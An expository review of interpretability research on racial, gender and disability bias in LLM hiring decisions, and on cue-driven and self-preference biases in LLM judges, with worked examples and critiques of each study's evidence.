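Telling a model to ignore race has a different effect from leaving race out of the prompt. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two approaches. Instructions reduced most of the gaps between groups, but they moved the models' answers further from those they gave when the prompt omitted race and gender.

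### How affine concept editing works

Affine concept editing, the method Karvonen and Marks used, tries to hide race and gender inside the network. It replaces the signal for each with a neutral value. For race, the steps at each layer are as follows:

1. Run the model on short, artificial decision prompts that contain white or Black names. Average the activations over all tokens to get r₊ for one group and r₋ for the other.
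2. Subtract the averages and divide each dimension by its standard deviation σ. Scale the result to length 1. This gives the race direction, u ∝ (r₊ − r₋) / σ.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. When the model screens a résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint, v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

They compute a gender direction in the same way and apply both edits at every token and layer.

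Suppose activations have only two dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages are r₊ = (7, 4) and r₋ = (3, 1). Their difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so u = (0.8, 0.6). The averages lie at 8 and 3 along u, so b = 5.5.

Suppose one résumé produces the activation (9, 3) with a white name and (5, 0) with a Black name. Their components along u are 9 and 4. The edit subtracts 3.5u from the first and adds 1.5u to the second, so both become (6.2, 0.9). Later layers then receive the same activation whichever name the résumé has. In a real model, the two activations would also differ in other directions, so the edit would make them more alike but not identical.

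A simpler edit would set the position along u to 0, but 0 is far from both groups' averages of 8 and 3. Karvonen and Marks found that this kind of edit stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers.

Dividing by σ reduces the influence of dimensions that vary a lot for other reasons. But u then usually differs from the raw difference between the groups, so part of that difference remains after the edit, and a probe could probably still detect race. Karvonen and Marks aim to remove the effect of race on decisions, not everything the model represents about it.

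### What the edit removes

After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The table shows how the edit affected general ability, measured by MMLU accuracy, and the share of candidates accepted with the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU | Candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
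| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting the bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point racial gap by accepting more of the less favoured group would raise the average by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap would add another 6. The edit therefore seems to have made this model more lenient in general. With the simpler prompts, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points in any model.

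In the most informative test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Editing the race direction removed most of this gap, even though that direction was derived from prompts with names.

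The colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so the original gap alone would not show that the models had inferred race. The success of the edit makes it more likely that they had. Editing random directions in the same way would be a useful control.

This result is better than the one from removing race features on realistic patient notes, although the tasks and models differ. Karvonen and Marks also tried to use sparse autoencoder features to predict which models would become biased with realistic prompts. They found a suggestive correlation, but the sample was small, and the same approach did not consistently predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

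### Searching for a race subspace

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, looked for a representation of race in a group of directions, or subspace, instead of a single direction. They asked Gemma 2B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to decide on university and job applications with names that suggested the applicants' race. Unlike the larger models, Gemma admitted 26% more white than Black applicants. Llama hired 60% more Asian than white applicants.

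To measure bias, they present each profile with names from four racial groups and take the standard deviation of the four decisions, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The bias score is the average over all profiles, multiplied by 100. It is 0 if the decision never varies and 50 if every profile is accepted with names from two groups and rejected with names from the other two. A model that rejects everyone also scores 0, so they also report the change in the acceptance rate. Several anti-bias instructions made Gemma reject everyone, while a simple request not to discriminate raised its bias score for hiring from 8.55 to 20.34.

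Nguyen and Tan trained the subspace with distributed alignment search, which uses interchange interventions. Each intervention patches only the part of an activation that lies inside the subspace. For example, a patch might go from Deandre's weak application into Scott's strong one. If the subspace carries race, the model should then judge Scott's qualifications as if the application had Deandre's name on it. To get the target answer for training, Nguyen and Tan put Deandre's name on Scott's application and ran the model. They then adjusted the subspace so that the patched run gave that answer as often as possible.

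The best subspace for Gemma's admissions decisions matched the expected answer in 85% of test cases. It was at the last token of the prompt, in layer 10 of 18, and had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions. Because training swaps whole names, this subspace may also encode gender or anything else about a name that affects the decision.

To reduce bias, they replaced each applicant's part of the activation in this subspace with the average over all applicants.

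| Model and task | Bias score | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.54 → 5.75 | +5.0 points |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.55 → 5.31 | +2.3 points |
| Llama, admissions | 14.20 → 9.58 | +1.1 points |
| Llama, hiring | 26.79 → 37.84 | −12.5 points |

In Llama's hiring decisions, averaging reversed the bias instead of removing it. The acceptance rate for white applicants rose from 50% to 84.5%, while the rate for Asian applicants fell from 83% to 19.75%.

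### Why the subspace transferred poorly

Nguyen and Tan then applied the subspace from Gemma's admissions decisions to three new settings. In hiring, it lowered the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67. However, removing a random subspace also lowered the score, to 3.95, so much of this improvement may have little to do with race.

Results were worse in the other two settings. When the admissions prompt presented the same facts as a bulleted list, averaging over the subspace cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, the same averaging reduced the bias score from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the model's entire activation at that position reduced it about as much, to 5.05.

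One likely reason is that the training objective rewards any subspace that produces the right answer. By layer 10, the last position may already combine the applicant's race with the qualifications and a tentative decision. A 500-dimensional subspace could include some of that mixture, which might be encoded differently for another prompt.

Karvonen and Marks instead average over all tokens and many kinds of decision, which should cancel out much of what is specific to one prompt. They also edit every token and layer, so they can weaken the race signal near the name before attention heads carry it to the last position. Removing a signal is also easier than exchanging it, because an exchange has to produce a particular new answer. However, the two studies share no models, and those Karvonen and Marks edited are at least four times as large. Trying both methods on the same model would show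 how much the method matters.

### What changes with instruction tuning

Wang and colleagues compared ten pairs of base and tuned models to test whether post-training causes the demographic effects. The table shows the regression coefficients and, in the last two columns, their equivalents in months of work experience. Each equivalent is the coefficient divided by the coefficient for one year of experience in the same models, multiplied by 12.

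| Attribute | Base coefficient | Tuned coefficient | Base, in months | Tuned, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.026 | +0.126 | +3.3 | +3.8 |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −4.4 | −2.6 |

Wang and colleagues report that tuning increases the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%. But the coefficients for qualifications also rose by 235% to 352%. The base models chose almost at random, and qualifications explained almost none of their choices, perhaps partly because base models handle this kind of prompt poorly. A model that chooses less randomly will have larger coefficients for everything it responds to.

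Relative to work experience, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only slightly, and the disability penalty shrank. The comparison is good evidence that post-training increases demographic effects on the final choice. It is weaker evidence that post-training makes demographics more important relative to work experience, and for disability it suggests the opposite. It also can't show which part of post-training is responsible.

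### Disability in the training data

To explain why disabled candidates fare worse, Wang and colleagues examined the safety examples in the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, the only model family in their study with fully open training data. There are 110,295 of these examples, about 5% of the full dataset. Disability comes up in 4.6% of them, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The difference is larger among examples that advocate equal standing for a group, where disability appears 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

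This evidence is correlational and covers only three groups in one dataset. People also write about those groups differently elsewhere, including in the pretraining data. Training the same base model with more examples about disability would test whether the imbalance matters.

Wang and colleagues also tracked the effect of a demographic label through the layers of Olmo 3 32B. They changed one candidate's label, for example from non-disabled to disabled, and measured the change in the activation at the last token. They then projected this change onto the output direction for choosing that candidate:

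effect at layer l = (h_changed − h_original) · (w₁ − w₂).

Here w₁ and w₂ are the unembedding vectors for the answers "1" and "2", so this is a version of the logit lens. Subtracting the base model's effect from the tuned model's gives the shift due to tuning. The shifts were near zero in early layers. In the last layer, they were +0.267 for women, +0.440 for Black candidates and −0.083 for disabled candidates.

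Changing the label tests the label's causal effect. The projection only measures activations, so it can't show that a particular layer produces the bias or that the early layers ignore the label.

### A direction for competence

A model might favour some candidates because it infers that they are more competent. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such an inference in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They wrote expert statements, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and novice statements, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They then subtracted the average activation for the novice statements from the average for the expert statements to get a competence direction, e. A prompt's competence score is the projection of its last token's activation onto e.

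The score responds to relevant information. When a user asks about a job, the score is usually higher if the user works in that job than if they work in an unrelated one. Steering Gemma-2-9B and Llama along e also made the wording of their answers more complex.

Fuentes and Mueller adapted their hiring task from Karvonen and Marks. They computed a second direction, e_H, from résumés that matched the job and résumés that didn't. The table shows the share of candidates the models hired when steered along each direction.

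| Model | Direction | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Competence (e) | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Match with job (e_H) | 39.4% | 48.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Competence (e) | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Match with job (e_H) | 71.4% | 78.2% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Competence (e) | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Match with job (e_H) | 2.7% | 95.3% | 100.0% |

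Steering along either direction can change decisions, but this doesn't prove that the models normally use these directions to judge competence. On the task where Fuentes and Mueller tuned the steering strength, they chose pushes five or ten times as large as the average difference between expert and novice statements. A candidate's name would probably have a much smaller effect.

Steering Llama along directions for adaptability and collaboration also changed hiring rates, though less than steering down along e did. Most of the directions for work-related qualities are similar to one another, so e may partly represent a general favourable impression.

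The evidence from the models' unsteered decisions is also mixed. Candidates whom the Gemma models accepted had slightly higher competence scores than those they rejected (35.07 versus 34.84 in Gemma-2-2B), but in Llama, rejected candidates tended to have slightly higher scores. The competence direction comes from users' statements about themselves, so it may not be the one Llama uses to judge a third person.

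### Whether race and gender change inferred competence

Fuentes and Mueller state in their abstract that gender, race and socioeconomic status influence the models' representation of expertise. They tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm a woman" to questions about work. The main text describes some racial differences, such as higher scores for Black and white users than for Asian and Hispanic users in Gemma-2-2B, but the caption to the same results reports no significant differences by gender or race. The evidence for socioeconomic status is stronger, because socioeconomic status also affected the reading level of the models' answers.

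The hiring results contain a similar contradiction. The main text concludes that the internal signals differ between demographic groups, but an appendix reports no significant differences in competence scores or hiring rates. Average scores in Gemma-2-2B ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07 across Black and white men and women.

This doesn't rule out a small effect. In Gemma-2-2B, men's average score was about 0.13 higher than women's, more than half of the gap between accepted and rejected candidates. Gemma-2-9B showed no consistent difference of this kind. With only 111 résumés per group, a hiring rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points. The confidence intervals also treat the groups as separate samples, and comparing each résumé with itself under different names would be more sensitive. The evidence therefore neither supports nor refutes the abstract's claim for race and gender.

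### The missing link between name and decision

The proposed explanation is that a name or other demographic cue changes the competence a model infers, which then changes its decision. Researchers have shown that such cues can change decisions, and the success of affine concept editing suggests that an internal signal for race or gender is involved. Steering a model along the competence direction can also change its decisions. But nobody has shown that demographic cues change inferred competence, or that such a change accounts for a hiring gap. The models that Fuentes and Mueller tested had no significant gap to explain.

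Some of the models' behaviour fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues found that tuned models gave more weight to the same general skills when a candidate was a woman, Black or disabled. When a résumé listed no work experience, women and disabled candidates did worse than their other details predicted. Employers show similar patterns when they use group membership to guess at ability. But a model could also favour Black candidates without rating them as more competent, for example if post-training had taught it to avoid rejecting them.

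The models that Karvonen and Marks edited would allow a direct test of whether the bias works through inferred competence, because they do show a gap in interview rates. Researchers could derive a competence direction from descriptions of candidates and check whether changing only the name on a résumé changes its score along that direction. They could then give each résumé the score it had under the other name, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If the bias does work through inferred competence, this swap should shrink the gap, while the same swap along random directions should not. If the gap stayed the same, race and gender would have to affect the decision in some other way.

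## Biased scoring by models used as judges

Developers often use instruction-tuned models to judge other models' answers. The judge either rates a single answer, for example from 1 to 10, or picks the better of two. Developers use these verdicts in benchmark rankings and in preference data for post-training, so a biased judge can pass its bias on to other models.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers that deserve a tie. The bias score is

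b = P(judge prefers the answer with the feature) − P(judge prefers the other answer).

In one set of 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In another set, the answers differed only in whether they used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
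| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The Llama and Gemini judges preferred longer answers, while Claude slightly preferred shorter ones. Claude's preference may be due to chance, since it reflects a difference of only six pairs out of 50, but the contrast with Llama is large. When Soumik cut one answer short, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. The order of the answers had little effect.

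### Seven cues on the same answers

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for internal signals behind such biases. They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common sense and social reasoning, and had a pool of six models answer them. They then made a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer for each of seven cues. Without a cue, Llama-3.1-8B gave an average score of 5.84 out of 10, and the table shows how these versions changed that average.

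| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | Begins with "GPT-4:" | +0.01 | Begins with "GPT-2:" | −0.38 |
| Verbosity | Slightly longer | +0.16 | Shorter | −0.60 |
| Bandwagon | Note that most reviewers liked it | −0.46 | Note that most reviewers disliked it | −1.56 |
| Authority | Added citation | +0.02 | "Citation needed" markers | −0.79 |
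| Sentiment | Neutral, scholarly wording | +0.17 | Emotional wording | −0.07 |
| Refinement | Note that it was carefully revised | +0.77 | Note that nobody reviewed it | −0.57 |
| Diversity | Author from a positively viewed group | −0.19 | Author is "a known extremist" | −0.94 |

Unfavourable cues also lowered the average score from each of the other six judges (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-12B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1). The drop ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B.

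A note about earlier reviewers could be real evidence of quality, so Xu and colleagues asked people to compare answers with and without six of the cues. The people rated the two versions as almost exactly equal, but they saw both together, while the judge saw only one. The paper's prompt templates also give the judge the answer without the question. An answer that ends "Therefore, the answer is (B)" is hard to rate this way, so the judge may have relied on the cues more than it would in ordinary use.

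### Estimating a subspace for each cue

For each answer, Xu and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, after every layer, in the three mid-sized open models. The shift caused by a cue at layer l is

Δh_l = h_l(answer with cue) − h_l(same answer without cue).

They used only pairs in which the cue moved the score by at least 2 points in the expected direction, and estimated a bias direction in two ways:

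- **From the shifts:** take their mean, their geometric median (which outliers affect less) or their first principal component.
- **From a boundary:** train a linear classifier to separate unmodified answers from the biased ones whose activations lie furthest from them, then take the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, directions from the same method had cosine similarities of at least 0.91, and directions from different methods had similarities of 0.55 to 0.65. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that both methods find a common axis.

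However, the two methods can give related directions because they use the same data. Suppose a cue shifts the average activation by (3, 1), and activations for ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 3 in the first dimension and 1 in the second. The mean shift gives the direction (3, 1). Linear discriminant analysis, one of the boundary methods, divides each component by the variance in that dimension and gives (1/3, 1). The cosine similarity between these directions is 0.6, although both come from the same average shift.

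The shifts for each cue vary in direction but lie mostly in a small subspace. Across the five cue versions analysed, the first principal component explained 39% to 47% of the variation, and the first five together explained 83% to 89%. Some of that subspace may represent the low score, because nearly all the selected answers lost at least 2 points and, at this position, the judge is about to produce the score.

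### Steering scores in both directions

To test whether these directions affect the score, Xu and colleagues added one direction at a single layer while Llama-3.1-8B rated unmodified answers. They used the greatest strength that kept at least 93% of the outputs valid and preserved the ranking of the answers about as well as the written cue did.

The table shows the effect of each unfavourable cue and of steering, measured by Wasserstein distance. This is the average number of points that scores must move to turn one distribution into another.

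| Cue | Written cue | Its own direction | Other cues' directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bandwagon | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Diversity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Refinement | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.61 | 1.46 | not tested | 0.19 |

Random vectors of equal size had 6 to 11 times less effect, so the size of the push alone does not explain the result. This control is fairly easy to pass, since a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any direction that affects the score. Another cue's direction, which is a harder test, had about 40% to 45% of the effect. This suggests that the cues' directions share a component but also have components specific to each cue. The shared component might simply represent a low score. A direction computed from good and bad answers without cues would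 help test this.

Steering had the strongest effect in the last two layers, but interventions there provide little evidence about the origin of a bias. Effects in the middle of the network are more informative. At layer 15, much weaker steering along a bandwagon direction moved scores by 1.74 points, close to the effect of the written note.

Xu and colleagues also subtracted the directions while the judge rated answers with unfavourable cues. On answers not used to estimate the directions, this closed 54% of the gap to the original scores for authority, 51% for bandwagon and 45% for refinement. Having a model rewrite the answers to remove the cue closed only 9% to 15%.

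They present this as a causal test, not a practical way to remove bias. They subtracted the directions only from answers they knew to be affected. Subtracting them from every answer would probably inflate fair scores, since these directions also move the scores of unmodified answers.

### Predicting biased scores on new benchmarks

Next, Xu and colleagues used the bias directions to predict when a judge would score an answer at least 1 point too low. They projected the activations at each layer onto these directions and trained a logistic regression on the projections from six benchmarks. They tested it on the other three, which covered social reasoning, social bias and graduate-level science.

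The predictor had an AUROC of 0.82 on the three held-out benchmarks and 0.87 on new questions from the six familiar ones. GPT-4o-mini, which saw only the text, reached 0.62 on the held-out benchmarks. A more complex predictor with extra features did better on the familiar benchmarks (0.90) but worse on the held-out ones (0.75). With other choices of the three held-out benchmarks, the simple predictor's AUROC was 0.80 to 0.83.

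The bias signal therefore carries over to new subjects, but the test doesn't show that it carries over to new kinds of bias, because the same seven cues appear in training and testing. The predictor might also do well by identifying the cue, since bandwagon notes lower scores far more than emotional wording does. It also uses activations from the last layers, which largely determine the score. Comparing it with predictors given only the type of cue, or only the judge's score, would show how much the bias directions add.

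### From a direction to a mechanism

The study shows that Llama-3.1-8B has internal directions that track these biases and can be used to control its scores. Xu and colleagues do not claim that the model normally produces the biases through these directions, and they did not look for the attention heads or MLP blocks that write the signal.

Studies of ordinary judging suggest where in a model to look for the source of biased scores. Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, inserted errors into summaries and patched activations in two models fine-tuned as judges. In Themis, which is based on Llama-3-8B, attention in layers 13 to 15 carried information about the error to the last position, and later MLP blocks turned it into a rating. The rating was readable with the logit lens only from about layer 26. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) similarly reports that patching could change a judge's verdict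 before the verdict was readable. Across 41 judges, patching first had this effect at a median of 58% of the way through the network.

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) found that five instruction-tuned models used many of the same middle and late components to rate an item and to classify it, but then used some separate later components to produce the answer in each format. This may explain why Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

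These studies changed the content that the judge was meant to assess, so they don't show whether a misleading cue affects the score through the same components. Patching those components between answers with and without a reviewer note would test this. The cues might act through different early components but the same later ones, as other misleading cues seem to.

Finding the components would not explain why the judge responds to a cue. It might treat a reviewer note as evidence, or it might mark the answer down for containing irrelevant text. A penalty for irrelevant text would fit the lower scores after favourable reviewer notes, but not the higher scores after notes about careful revision. Adding a neutral note, such as the date of the answer, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

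### Preferring its own answers

Judges often choose their own answers over those of other models. This is not necessarily a bias, because the judge's answer may be better. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families also voted on which summary was better, and their votes were used to separate Llama's justified choices of its own summary from its unjustified ones.

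They then tried to remove the unjustified preference by steering at the middle layers. One steering vector was the average difference between activations for unbiased and biased choices. They trained another to produce the desired choices. The table shows how many votes each method reversed when the prompt did not say who wrote the summaries. An ideal method would reverse all the votes in the first column and none in the other two.

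| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Trained vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The average-difference vector mostly turns votes for Llama into votes for GPT-3.5, whichever summary is better. It can control the choice, but it doesn't isolate an unjustified preference.

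A later study by some of the same researchers suggests that much of this preference has little to do with authorship. A judge that got a question wrong may also be bad at recognising the right answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question:

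self-preference = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks the other model's inferior answer).

In both cases, the alternative is the same better answer. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B picked its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, but its self-preference by this measure was only 0.3 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time, and its self-preference was 19.3 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Results were similar, though less precise, when the other model had given the same wrong answer as the judge, so the remaining self-preference is probably not just the judge agreeing with the answer.

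Steering studies need the same control. If the vector from Barzdukas and colleagues also reversed votes for a third model's inferior summaries, it would be correcting poor judgement in general.

### Recognition, style and quality

The remaining preference could come from a judge recognising its own text. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, asked models which of two texts they had written and, separately, which was better. The two results were closely related (R² from 0.61 to 0.89, depending on the type of text), because models tended to say they had written whichever text they considered better. Quality didn't explain everything, because 21 of 23 model configurations still recognised their own text more often than chance in a regression that estimated accuracy against equally capable models.

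They then trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim text by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own. After this training, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher on average when used as a judge. Training Qwen to claim text by GPT-OSS 120B had a smaller effect of 0.33 places. This suggests that beliefs about authorship can influence judgements. However, the training rewarded the model for selecting text in a particular style, and it may have continued to select that style when asked about quality.

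*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) shows that a judge's preference for its own answers can depend on both style and agreement. Replacing words with synonyms reduced this self-preference, but having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer increased it. The judge still favoured answers it agreed with after the differences in style were removed.

Evidence from model internals about how models recognise their own text is limited. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model gave an average probability of about 0.85 that it had written its own summaries and 0.16 that it had written human ones. Steering the model along directions related to its uncertainty or surprise at text raised both figures to 0.99 or lowered both to 0.05. The steering therefore changed how readily the model claimed any text, not how well it recognised its own. Most of the effect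 came from activations outside the summary.

A direct test would change only the authorship signal while a judge compares two equally good answers, one of which it wrote. If recognition causes the preference, weakening that signal should bring the judge's choices closer to 50–50 without making it worse at comparing answers by other models.
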